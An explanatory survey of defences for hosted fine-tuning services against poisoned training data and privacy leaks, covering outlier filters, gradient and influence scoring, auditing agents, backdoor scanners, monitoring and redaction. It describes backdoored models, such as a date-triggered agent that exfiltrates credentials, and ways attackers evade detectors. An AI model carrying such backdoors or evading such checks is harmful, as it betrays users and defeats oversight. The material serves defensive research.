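An outlier test relies on poisoned examples being statistically different from the rest, so it doesn't need a list of harmful subjects. The simplest version uses a small language model to measure perplexity, which is how hard the text is to predict, and flags text that scores high. A rare string of letters in the middle of a normal complaint would stand out.

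ONION, a method from 2021, applies this idea to single words and deletes those that make the surrounding text less predictable. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested it in *GradSentry* on Llama-2-7B, with four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger. In 11 of the 16 combinations, the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time. ONION cut the success rate of one of the rare-word attacks from 84.6% to 5.9%, but it hardly affected triggers based on writing style, which leave no odd word to delete. It also deleted useful words, and the models' accuracy on clean questions fell by 8 to 25 percentage points.

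Poisoned examples can also look more normal than clean ones. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports that poisoned inputs had lower median perplexity than clean ones on all three tasks tested. The paper also tested a filter that looked for examples whose answers still had a high loss after two epochs of training. Its AUROC, the chance that a random poisoned example gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, was 0.029 on one task and 0.000 on the other two, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The model had learned the poisoned answers faster than the clean ones. Neither this filter nor one based on perplexity found more than a few poisoned examples at a threshold that flagged 5% of the clean data. Discarding the examples with the lowest scores would have worked here, but a defender would have to know in advance that poisoned examples score low.

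### Looking inside the model

Other tests examine the model's internal activations for each example. Activation clustering compresses these activations and uses them to sort the examples into groups, since the poisoned examples may form a group of their own. Spectral signature analysis finds the directions in which the activations vary most and flags the examples that lie farthest along them.

Improta tested both on poison without a trigger. She took a file of 1,200 coding examples and replaced between 5% and 20% of the secure answers with working but insecure code, leaving the requests as they were. She then trained three small coding models on the result. The *F*₁ score combines precision *P*, the share of flagged examples that are really poisoned, with recall *R*, the share of poisoned examples that the test flags:

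*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

On a scale where a perfect test scores 1, spectral signatures never scored above 0.34 and activation clustering never scored above 0.40. Both reached those scores only when a fifth of the file was poisoned. When the file contained 60 poisoned examples, spectral signatures at best found about 17 of them and wrongly flagged about 100 clean ones. On a file with no poisoned examples, one version of activation clustering wrongly flagged 61% of the examples.

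An ordinary security scanner, which searches code for known unsafe patterns without using a model, did better. It found 35 of the 60 with 80 false alarms, and it raised 91 false alarms on the clean file. The router firm has no such scanner for advice written in plain English, although it could write a rule to catch the advice it fears most.

Poisoned examples that contain a trigger are easier to separate from clean ones. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, a clustering method called CUBE found at least 98% of the poisoned examples every time. But on one file of 5,000 questions, 500 of them poisoned, it had perfect recall and an *F*₁ of only 0.397. This implies a precision of 0.397 / (2 − 0.397), or about 25%, so CUBE must have also flagged some 1,500 clean questions.

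### Measuring how an example moves the model

Zhao and colleagues proposed a different test, which scores each example by its gradient. This is the set of changes to the weights that training on that example alone would call for. For the model's last layer, the gradient is a matrix, and its singular values σ₁, σ₂, … measure how strongly it acts in separate directions. Zhao and colleagues take the 16 largest, divide each by their sum to get shares *p*₁ … *p*₁₆, and compute

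*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*₁₆ log *p*₁₆) / log 16.

*H* is 0 if a single direction accounts for the whole gradient and 1 if all 16 contribute equally. Eight equal directions would give log 8 / log 16 = 0.75. A poisoned example has to teach the model both the normal task and the link to the trigger, and the researchers argue that this spreads its gradient over more directions. Their method looks for two peaks in the distribution of scores and discards all examples that score above the gap between them. If it finds no clear gap, it discards all examples that score above 0.7.

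GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations, and it kept doing so when the poisoned share ranged from 1% to 90%. The amount of clean data it removed varied. On the poisoned WebQA files, only a little over half of what it removed was poison. GraCeFul, an earlier method that clusters gradients, removed almost no clean data from those files but missed about a tenth of the poison. On files with no poison, GradSentry removed less data than both clustering methods. The table shows the share each filter removed.

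| Dataset | CUBE | GraCeFul | GradSentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 20.6% | 47.5% | 10.6% |
| FreebaseQA | 33.8% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| CoQA | 43.2% | 22.4% | 0.1% |
| NQ | 8.8% | 8.3% | 0.6% |

At GradSentry's average of 2.8%, the router firm would lose about 127 of its 4,500 conversations, which it could easily spare. The whole check would take less than four minutes on a data-centre graphics chip, at 20 to 50 milliseconds per example.

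The perfect detection rate warrants more caution because every attack in the main tests added the same ending to its answers, an invitation to click on a malicious link. Zhao and colleagues also caught every example they designed to evade their method, but these had the same ending. A poisoned reply that reads like ordinary support advice might be much harder to detect. The method also requires access to a model's weights. OpenAI or Microsoft could run it on GPT-4.1, but their customers would have to use an open-weight model as a stand-in.

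Influence scores ask a more specific question, namely how much a training example contributes to a particular behaviour. Let *g*ᵢ be the gradient of the loss on training example *i* and *g*ₜ the gradient on a test answer. One training step on *i* with learning rate η moves the weights by −η*g*ᵢ, which changes the loss on the test answer by about

−η *g*ₜ · *g*ᵢ.

If *g*ₜ · *g*ᵢ is large and positive, training on *i* makes the test answer more likely. Influence functions refine this estimate to predict the effect of adding or removing the example without retraining the model.

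In *f-INE* (2025), researchers added instructions with a negative slant on Joe Biden to a training file, then ranked the file by influence on answers about him. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 60% of the biased instructions, compared with 44% for an earlier method and 20% expected by chance. *DATE-LM* (2025) reports that, in one setting, removing the 30 most influential examples made a retrained model safer than removing the 30 that a moderation classifier picked. Both tests started from a known kind of bad behaviour. Likewise, the router firm would need to suspect that firewall advice was the problem before it could usefully rank its file by influence on that advice.

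*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), a study of models that summarise text, proposes using influence as a first filter. The highest-scoring 20% of examples, which for the router firm would be 900 conversations, then go through a second check of their meaning. The reasoning is that poison has to move the model unusually far to plant a lasting bias. But poisoned examples may not always score highly, because the study computes the scores after the model has trained on the file. By then, a model may predict poisoned answers almost perfectly, as in the *BenchDoor* experiments, and an example with almost no loss normally has a very small gradient.

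### Why judging one example at a time has a limit

A classifier that scores each line separately gives a line the same score whatever else is in the file. If a poisoned line could also appear in an honest user's file, any threshold strict enough to reject it will reject the honest user's line too. Better classifiers can reduce mistakes about single lines, but they can't detect a pattern that exists only across many lines.

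Suppose 60 of the router firm's 4,500 conversations mention a certain product code, and in 50 of them the agent advises the caller to switch off the firewall. The same advice appears in 45 of the other 4,440, or about 1%. Each reply on its own looks like a shortcut a tired agent might take. Only a count across the file shows that the code and the advice go together. Anyone who suspected this link could check it in seconds, but a file contains an enormous number of possible pairs of phrase and behaviour, and many will look suspicious by chance.

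*Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, shows that harmless-looking data can still train harmful behaviour, and other researchers have found the same. For this reason, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, 2025) had an AI agent inspect the whole training file and the fine-tuned model.

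### Mixing in safe examples and holding the model back

A provider that can't find the poisoned examples can still change how the model trains. The obvious method is to add examples of good behaviour, so that training on the customer's task also reinforces the safeguards. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared this method with several alternatives in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They used four training files of bad answers about code, law, medicine and security, all known to cause emergent misalignment.

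Spreading randomly chosen safe conversations through these files, in amounts from 1% to 50%, reduced misalignment only partly and made more of the models' answers incoherent. Choosing the conversations more carefully worked better. The researchers trained several misaligned models on purpose and scored each safe conversation by

*s* = (*L*₁ − *L*₀) / (*L*₀ + ε),

where *L*₁ is its average loss under the misaligned models, *L*₀ its loss under the original model, and ε a small constant that keeps very low values of *L*₀ from distorting the ranking. A high score marks a good answer that a misaligned model would be unlikely to give. Many of the top-scoring answers were refusals, which again led to incoherent answers, so the researchers filtered them out. The remaining selection gave the best overall results in their comparison. The extra training cost grows with the amount of added data.

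Another approach is to penalise the model for drifting too far from its starting point. The training loss becomes

*L* + λ*D*,

where *L* is the usual loss, *D* measures how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved from the original model's on the same text, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With an adapter, the original predictions are easy to get, since the software can simply switch the adapter off. This penalty was effective against emergent misalignment, but it also hindered learning on an arithmetic task that required the model to behave very differently from before. The penalty can't tell a change that the customer wants from one that an attacker wants. A lower learning rate has a similar drawback, although it did raise the number of poisoned examples needed in the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments by Souly and colleagues.

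Two more unusual methods steer the model towards bad behaviour during training and are switched off afterwards. One adds an "evil" direction to the model's internal activations, and the other starts each training example with an instruction to be malicious. Because these additions already make bad answers more likely, training builds less of that tendency into the weights. Both methods reduced emergent misalignment in supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement fine-tuning, adding the evil direction sometimes prevented the model from learning its task at all.

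Kaczér and colleagues measured general misconduct, and their results may not carry over to a backdoor that stays inactive until its trigger appears. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) describe a defence against backdoors in which the defender plants a second trigger, trains the model so that the two backdoors merge, and then breaks the merged backdoor with further training. Kim and Lee report much lower attack success rates with little loss in the model's ability to follow instructions. But defences often work only against the kind of attack they were built for. When Li and colleagues paired attacks and defences from before, during and after fine-tuning, a defence from one stage rarely stopped an attack from another.

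### Dropping suspects during training

A provider can also rescore the examples during training and reduce the weight of those that look suspicious. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) does this with influence scores, identifying the examples that contribute most to toxic output and suppressing their effect without deleting them. Scores taken during training can reveal things that a check beforehand can't, such as how quickly the model learns each answer. But the router firm's model will also learn the staff's standard replies quickly, so speed alone is weak evidence of poison.

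If suspected examples are found only after training, *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* trains the finished model further to raise its loss on them, which avoids retraining from scratch. This depends on the earlier filtering having found the right examples, since any poisoned ones it missed keep their effect.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Unlike the methods above, voting offers guarantees against attacks that nobody has tried yet, though only for some tasks. Differential privacy offers another kind of guarantee by limiting how much any one record can change the model. Levine and Feizi (2020) developed the voting method for classifiers in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. They use a hash of each example to assign it to one of *k* parts, train a separate model on each part, and let the models vote on every new input.

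Adding one poisoned example changes one part and therefore one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winning class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up *n*₂, the result can't change as long as the number of added examples is at most

(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − 1) / 2, rounded down.

The formula subtracts 1 because a tie could go to the runner-up. With 50 models and a vote of 35 to 15, it gives 19/2 = 9.5, so nine poisoned examples can't change the answer. Nine switched votes would make the count 26 to 24, and a tenth could make it 25 to 25. The guarantee holds whatever the nine examples contain, even if nobody finds them. Editing an existing example counts as two changes, because the edited version may be assigned to a different part, so with the same vote the guarantee covers only four edits.

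Each model in the vote sees much less data. The router firm's 4,500 conversations would give each of 50 models 90. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the result for at least half the test images against more than 500 added examples on a simple task, recognising handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, they could do so against only nine added examples.

Later work improved the guarantees against poisoning. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) includes each example in the training data of several models, and *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round of voting between the two leading classes. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses the models' internals to calculate how much label tampering they can withstand, instead of assuming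 the worst case for every affected model.

Because of that worst-case assumption, the guarantee probably understates the protection. Even a unanimous vote of 50 models is guaranteed to withstand only 24 added examples, fewer than a typical backdoor needs in a single model. But the formula assumes that one poisoned example is enough to take over a model completely. If each model needed about 50, an attacker would have to add about 500 to switch ten votes. This is only a rough estimate, because Souly and colleagues didn't test files as small as 90 examples.

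Free text is much harder because the method needs a fixed set of classes. If 50 models are asked how to fix a dropped connection, they will write 50 different replies, and none will win a vote. The models could instead vote on each token in turn, with the vocabulary as the set of classes, but the guarantee for the whole reply would then be only as strong as the closest vote. If 26 models vote to begin with "Sorry" and 24 with "Thanks", the formula gives 1/2, which rounds down to zero. Changing the first word is harmless in itself, but the guarantees for the later words would no longer apply.

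Training also has to be repeatable, so that the same part always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi ensure this by sorting the examples and fixing the random seed, but a customer of a hosted service has limited control over training. Every answer also requires 50 models to respond. The router firm could still use a vote for a narrower job, such as sorting incoming messages into billing, deliveries and faults, where the models choose from a short list and a wrong choice is easy to define.

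## Testing the fine-tuned model before release

After training, the provider can test the model before anyone uses it, which can reveal problems that no check of the training file would find. For example, a file in which nothing looks wrong can still weaken the model's refusals, and the change is obvious when someone sends the model harmful requests.

A backdoor is much harder to find this way, because a tester who never types the trigger gets sound answers. A fixed list of harmful questions can miss it for the same reason. Some malicious files are designed to make a model comply with harmful requests only after a particular instruction, or only when the requests are written in a cipher, and the model may still refuse the same questions in plain English. The training file is the best source of clues about what the tester should type.

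### The tests that Microsoft and OpenAI run

Microsoft tests each fine-tuned OpenAI model before the customer can deploy it. Its software simulates a conversation with the model and looks for harmful answers in the same four categories it checks training files for: violence, sexual content, hate and fairness, and self-harm. If the model gives harmful answers too often, Microsoft blocks deployment, tells the customer which categories the answers fell into and doesn't charge for the training run. Customers can't change the thresholds.

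The documentation doesn't describe the simulated user's prompts. Microsoft's *Safety evaluations transparency note* describes a related tool for testing whole applications, in which one GPT-4o model writes hostile prompts and another grades the risk in the answers from very low to high. The fine-tuning test uses the same family of safety metrics, so it may well work similarly.

Microsoft logs only the verdict, "deployable" or "not deployable". This helps privacy, because a model trained on support conversations might repeat somebody's address during the test. But a customer whose model fails learns only the category, which doesn't help much in finding the training lines responsible. The test also wouldn't stop a model that recites Dana Whitlock's address. To test for that, the firm would have to plant invented secrets in its own file and measure their exposure.

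OpenAI also sets a pass threshold for each harm category and blocks models that fail. It shows customers the results by category and advises them to run their own evaluations. The results have not always been consistent. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer said they had retrained GPT-4.1 mini on a data-analysis file that had passed before, using the same seed and settings, and the new model failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this.

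### An AI agent as auditor

Egler and colleagues used an AI auditing agent that could follow up on anything suspicious it found. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, had access to the training file and to the model before and after fine-tuning. It decided when to stop investigating, then gave a risk score from 0 to 10 with its reasons.

The researchers varied which tools the agent had. It could read lines of the file, ask both models the same question, or run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. A tailored version of the benchmark let it rewrite the requests to fit a suspicion, for instance by adding a possible trigger. It could also get a summary of the whole file from a smaller model, and run Python code.

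The researchers fine-tuned 13 OpenAI models. Eight used attacks from the research literature: two taught the model to give harmful answers when it received a particular instruction, two hid harmful text by encoding it, two used insecure programming examples (one with a trigger and one without), one used subliminal learning from a misaligned teacher model, and one used a file in which 1% of the examples were adversarial. The other five used benign files, which held everyday instructions, rated chatbot answers, questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools. The researchers count more than 1,400 audits in total.

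The table shows the share of malicious audits the agent flagged at false positive rates of 0%, 1% and 5%. The AUROC here measures how well the risk scores separate malicious models from benign ones, and 0.5 again means guessing.

| Tools | 0% | 1% | 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to the models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| File | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
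| File, questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| File, questions, benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| File, questions, summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| File, questions, tailored benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| File, questions, tailored benchmark, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| All of these and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

When the agent could question the models but not read the file, it did barely better than guessing because it didn't know what to ask. It did far better when it could only read the file. When it could do both, it was able to solve one of the ciphers after viewing three examples, then send both models a harmful request in that cipher. The original model gave a confused reply, and the fine-tuned one answered the request. The agent caught the file with 1% adversarial examples through the summary. OpenAI's moderation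 tool had flagged some of the harmless lines in that file and none of the adversarial ones.

More tools did not always help. Adding the summary to the tailored benchmark cut detection at a 1% false positive rate from 47.7% to 4.2%, and adding Python then raised it to 56.2%. Swings this large suggest the exact figures are fragile. Each row uses 100 audits of benign models, so a 1% false positive rate means one false alarm. That result would be compatible with a true rate of about 5% even if the audits were independent, and the audits cover only five files. At a 5% false positive rate, the five largest sets of tools all had detection rates between 51% and 60%.

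The agent had the most trouble with subliminal learning. When it did flag that model, it was often because it mistook a harmless instruction to reply only with numbers for an attempt to get round the safeguards. It also gave high scores to the protein file because it mistook the contents for false medical information. Other false alarms were partly justified. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, and the everyday instructions came from Alpaca, a dataset known to weaken refusals. Whether such an alarm counts as an error depends on whether the provider is looking for attackers or for unsafe models.

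Pooling audits reduced the false alarms. A second agent read the reports of ten audits that had used only the file and questions, investigated further and gave a final score. This detected 49.4% of the malicious models with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single audit using the same tools. One such audit cost about $1 and the average training job cost $120, so ten audits and a final review would add perhaps a tenth to the cost of training.

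### Ten malicious jobs among 10,000

Most customers are honest, which makes even a low false positive rate expensive. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, ten of them malicious, and audits them all with the full set of tools:

true alarms = 10 × 0.562 ≈ 6

false alarms = 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

Only about one alarm in 19 points to a malicious job, and four malicious jobs raise no alarm. The proportion of correct alarms depends heavily on the assumed number of malicious jobs. If 100 of the 10,000 jobs were malicious, more than a third of the alarms would be correct.

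If the provider blocked every flagged model automatically, it would turn away about 18 honest customers for each attacker it stopped. Reviewing the reports by hand is more sensible, and a large company could feasibly review about 106 of them. The agent's reports make this easier because a reviewer can repeat the question that produced a harmful answer. An alarm based only on suspicion about the data deserves less weight. During the review, the provider can hold the model back and ask the customer what the file is for, or release the model under closer monitoring.

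A second audit of the flagged jobs would leave about three true alarms and one false alarm if the two audits made independent errors. But the protein file scored high on average over 20 audits, so a second audit would probably flag it again. Auditing only the flagged jobs again also can't recover the attacks that the first audit missed.

Half of the alarms would be correct only if the false positive rate fell to about 0.056%, or one honest job in 1,800. The pooled audits may or may not achieve that. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, a provider would need to audit about 5,300 honest jobs without a false alarm.

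### Searching for a trigger

Backdoor scanners look for the trigger by examining the model itself. The scanner Microsoft described in February works without the training file or a guess about the bad behaviour, but it needs the model's weights. It first prompts the model with the markers that normally open a turn in a conversation, which can make the model output fragments of its training data. Poisoned examples tend to appear among these fragments more often than clean ones. The scanner then picks out suspicious strings and tests each as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its answer much more predictable. The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor.

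*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also recovered a working trigger in most of six models trained to write insecure code. Microsoft acknowledges that backdoors with varied outputs are harder to detect, which matters for the router firm because bad firewall advice can take many forms. The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples, and Haselhorst, Flek and Mai found only weak evidence of this in their own backdoored model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026). Where memorisation is strong, the scanner's output could include customers' addresses along with the trigger. Microsoft's description of its fine-tuning test doesn't mention the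 scanner.

A tester who knows which behaviour to look for can try many possible triggers. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to test such methods. They tried the true trigger and about 24,000 random tokens on about 150 prompts each, or about 3.6 million answers per model. The true trigger had the highest attack success rate in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor.

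That setup was easier than real testing, because a real tester can't be sure the list includes the trigger. Methods that had to construct a trigger from scratch never found the real one, and instead produced strings that break a model's safeguards in general. Some first-place rankings also meant little, since in one model 97% of the random tokens produced the bad behaviour too. The router firm is better placed than most testers because it has a list of its own product codes and could ask for firewall advice with each one.

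### Comparing the model with its base

The provider of a fine-tuning service has both the base model and the fine-tuned model, so it can examine what training changed. With LoRA, the adapter is that change. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) takes the directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights most and translates them into lists of tokens. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top of one of these lists.

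Their best method ranked a token that named the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, all using one 4-billion-parameter model. The researchers knew which token to look for, but a real auditor would have to work out which listed words mattered. They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A method that looks for the trigger ranked it just as high in these controls as in the backdoored models. So a product code near the top of the router firm's list might only mean that the code is common in the firm's file.

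Attackers can defeat these comparisons. Methods that compare activations or output probabilities failed when the researchers trained the backdoored model to behave like its base on ordinary prompts. Methods that compare weights still worked in that case, but failed when the weights were arranged or trained differently. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a test that never runs the model found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, but in none of the 16 made by an attacker who knew how the test worked.

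Evasions like these mostly require control over the training process, which the publisher of an open-weight model has but a customer of a hosted service largely lacks. The comparisons may therefore work better inside a fine-tuning service than in their worst results, though the experiments used small open models rather than a commercial service.

Comparing a model's internal activations before and after fine-tuning can also detect harmful training that has no trigger. Parekh (2026) tested this in *CANARY* by mixing harmful medical advice into otherwise benign files. With 1% harmful examples, the method separated contaminated models from clean ones almost perfectly, while a test of the models' answers detected nothing below 7.5%. The main experiments used a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, and the largest of the four models had 2 billion. The method also needs scores from a clean fine-tuned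 model for comparison, and a provider doesn't normally have a clean version of a customer's file.

If the base model is unavailable, a tester can train a substitute. Haselhorst and colleagues took a public model assumed to be clean and trained it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The substitute copies the normal behaviour but not the hidden behaviour, so the two models disagree most on prompts that involve the trigger. In eight backdoored models, prompts with the trigger scored 7 to 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones on one measure. But a tester wouldn't have those prompts, and prompts that only came close to the trigger scored 0.5 to 33 standard deviations above ordinary ones. Haselhorst and colleagues had also specified by hand a few of the topics in their pool of test prompts, choosing ones near the triggers.

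Customers of hosted models generally can't see the weights. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes an audit that needs only queries to the base and fine-tuned models and the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each position. The auditor starts with a list of candidate tasks, which must include the poisoned task.

Egler and colleagues expected auditing agents to improve if they could use such internal evidence. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe one such method, by Minder and colleagues, in which an agent reads lists of tokens taken from a model's activations and describes what the fine-tuning was for. Newer models should also make better auditors. Claude Sonnet 4 is from 2025, and Egler and colleagues note that learning ciphers from a few examples was an advance on what models could do a year earlier. Better models could also help attackers, for example by writing files designed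 to mislead the auditor.

Human experts have also found audits difficult. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that some teams in a competition failed to uncover a model's hidden training after tens of hours of work, and that auditors in another case classified only one of five models correctly. It also cites an argument that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy to detect. If so, many of the scanners' results are too optimistic for an ordinary customer's file, where a backdoor would be mixed in with many legitimate changes.

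### Monitoring after release

A backdoor that no test activates may still be detectable in use. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that sends out a user's credentials only when its instructions give the date as 2026. A test that gives the date as 2025 would find nothing, but software that inspects each tool call (each action the agent requests from other software) could stop the transfer even if the trigger is unknown.

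Other monitors check the model's internals as it processes a prompt. *LoRAScan* (2026) looks for unusual spikes inside the adapter. In tests with 12,475 triggered prompts and as many clean ones, it rejected 98.5% of the triggered prompts and wrongly rejected 3.4% of the clean ones. At that rate, if the router firm's chatbot received 1,000 clean messages a day, LoRAScan would reject about 34 of them.

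Providers themselves monitor mainly for misuse. Microsoft filters prompts and answers for harmful content in real time, and separately looks for patterns that suggest abuse. If it finds any, it may review a sample of the customer's prompts and answers, first by automated means such as AI models and then, if necessary, by staff. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a similar process for GPT-5, though not specifically for fine-tuned models. OpenAI classifies requests by risk, warns organisations that repeatedly exceed a high threshold, and cuts off their access if this continues, usually after seven days.

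This protection requires the provider's systems to examine what people type. If Dana Whitlock gives the chatbot her new address and Microsoft's system flags the conversation, Microsoft may store the text for a person to read. Customers can apply for modified monitoring, which ends this storage and human review, although automated review may continue. Dana Whitlock can't apply because she isn't the customer. If Microsoft later detects severe or repeated abuse, it may limit the customer's access or ask the customer to allow human review again.

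Monitoring for violence or hate would not catch bad firewall advice. The router firm could look for it with less intrusion on privacy by counting how often its chatbot tells someone to switch off a firewall, grouped by the product code in the message. It would need to store only the counts, and a reviewer could start with any code that has an unusually high count.

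## Redaction and differential privacy

The router firm can detect bad firewall advice by counting how often it appears across many answers, but a leaked address causes harm the first time it appears. The firm can reduce that risk by redacting the file, removing or replacing personal details before upload. Whoever runs the training can also use differential privacy to limit each record's influence on the model.

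### Finding the personal data

The simplest detectors are patterns that match the shape of a personal detail, such as ten digits in a row. They work well for phone numbers and email addresses but not for names, which have no fixed shape. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 invented CVs containing 900 personal details. The patterns, together with a rule that searched for the applicant's name, which was already known, found 800. The 100 they missed were all names of referees. Adding a named-entity model, which marks people's names in running text, brought the total to 900, at a median of 13 milliseconds per CV.

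That perfect score is weak evidence of how well the method would work on messier text, because the CVs shared one layout and drew on only five referees. The known-name rule would still help the router firm, which has each customer's name and address on file and can search for exact matches.

Two other studies used harder text. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) included a set of English customer support messages, and *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) used invented documents in 25 languages. Both studies tested Presidio, Microsoft's free tool that combines patterns with a named-entity model, and a version of GLiNER, which looks for whatever kinds of detail the user names. They also tested OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small downloadable model that marks eight kinds of private detail, and general language models told to list the personal data. The table gives the *F*₁ scores.

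| Detector | Customer support | Documents in 25 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.430 | 0.195 |
| GLiNER | 0.349 | 0.320 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.596 | 0.512 |
| GPT-4o | 0.420 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | not tested | 0.597 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | not tested | 0.636 |

The two columns aren't comparable, because Uppala counted a detail as found only if its start and end were exactly right, while Vats and colleagues accepted any overlap.

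On the support messages, Privacy Filter had a recall of 0.841 and a precision of 0.462. If the router firm's file held 10,000 personal details, the filter would miss about 1,600 and wrongly flag about 9,800 other pieces of text, though some of these errors would only be misplaced boundaries. In a conversation with five details, it would find all five 42% of the time, assuming it finds each one independently.

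Names and addresses were the main weakness, with *F*₁ scores of 0.394 and 0.304, compared with 0.975 for email addresses and 0.920 for phone numbers. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) also reports poor results for addresses in OpenAI's own tests. Recall for private addresses was only 0.414, even in short sentences that first stated what the detail was, and fell to 0.214 without such a clue. Dana Whitlock's message lacks this clue too, since it gives her address without using the word "address".

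Yet the same model card reports a recall of 0.980 and a precision of 0.940 on a standard benchmark. Scores vary this much partly because benchmarks define personal data differently. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, relabelled one benchmark under a rule that the context must show what a number is. In five categories, this removed 59% to 86% of the examples that had a positive label before or after relabelling. In one removed example, "YV9022888" had been labelled as a passport number, although nothing in the sentence mentioned a passport. On *PIIBench* (2026), which merges several datasets, Presidio came first with an *F*₁ of just 0.14.

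The firm therefore needs to test a detector on its own conversations, and training the detector on some of them, once labelled, can also improve it. Uppala found that an older multilingual model overtook Privacy Filter on French, German and Spanish support messages after training on 100 labelled examples in each language.

General language models have a clearer advantage on sensitive or incomplete details. Vats and colleagues put health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth in their most sensitive group. Presidio found 7% of the details in that group, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. Presidio found 2% of partial details, such as a name cut to "J. Smith", and Claude found 84%. Newer models may well do better. But to use a general model, the firm must either send the unredacted text to another company or run an open-weight model itself.

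### Three ways to redact one record

After a detector finds the details, the firm can delete them, mask them with labels or replace them with invented ones. The table shows each method applied to Dana Whitlock's record.

| Method | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | This is. The replacement for order never came. | Thank you, Ms. The parcel came back to our depot on 3 March. I have sent it out again to. |
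| Masking | This is [PERSON_1], [ADDRESS_1]. The replacement for order [ORDER_1] never came. | Thank you, Ms [PERSON_1]. The parcel came back to our depot on 3 March. I have sent it out again to [ADDRESS_1]. |
| Replacement | This is Carol Benson, 9 Mill Road. The replacement for order 70356 never came. | Thank you, Ms Benson. The parcel came back to our depot on 3 March. I have sent it out again to 9 Mill Road. |

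Deleting personal details trains the model to write broken sentences. Masking them with labels keeps the sentence structure, and numbering the labels shows that the parcel went to the address in the prompt. But the model will probably learn to write "[ADDRESS_1]" to real callers, so the firm's software has to replace the label with the address from the customer's account. The firm also has to make sure that each person gets only one label. Yashwant and colleagues number each distinct piece of text separately, so "Dana Whitlock" and "Whitlock" would look like two people.

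Replacement gives the most natural training text, and any real name the detector missed is hard to pick out among the invented ones. The tool has to use the same invented address throughout a conversation. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) notes that Presidio's own replacement function can't do this with realistic details. The firm should also invent new details for each conversation, or anyone who reads the file could link all of one customer's complaints. A model can memorise invented details too, and might give a caller an invented delivery address, such as 9 Mill Road.

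The date stays in all three versions because it identifies nobody by itself. A redaction tool could also easily remove every date by accident. In tests reported in *SurrogateShield* (2026), only 51% of the items Presidio flagged as dates of birth were correct, because its rule matches dates of any kind.

### Identifying people without their names

Anyone with the depot's records could use the date 3 March to narrow down whose parcel came back. Details that are harmless on their own can identify someone when combined. Latanya Sweeney estimated that postal code, date of birth and gender were enough to single out 87% of the US population.

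Language models have made this kind of search cheap. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a summary of what each person had written. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. Each search cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link to their own profiles are easier to find than most. Years of forum comments also reveal more about a person than a single complaint about a router does. But one message can be enough to identify a customer if it mentions, for example, that they run the only vet's practice on a small island.

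Redaction also failed to protect some of the 125 scientists whose interviews Anthropic partly redacted and published. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tested 24 of the interviews and linked six to specific scientific works, which revealed the works' authors and in some cases the person interviewed.
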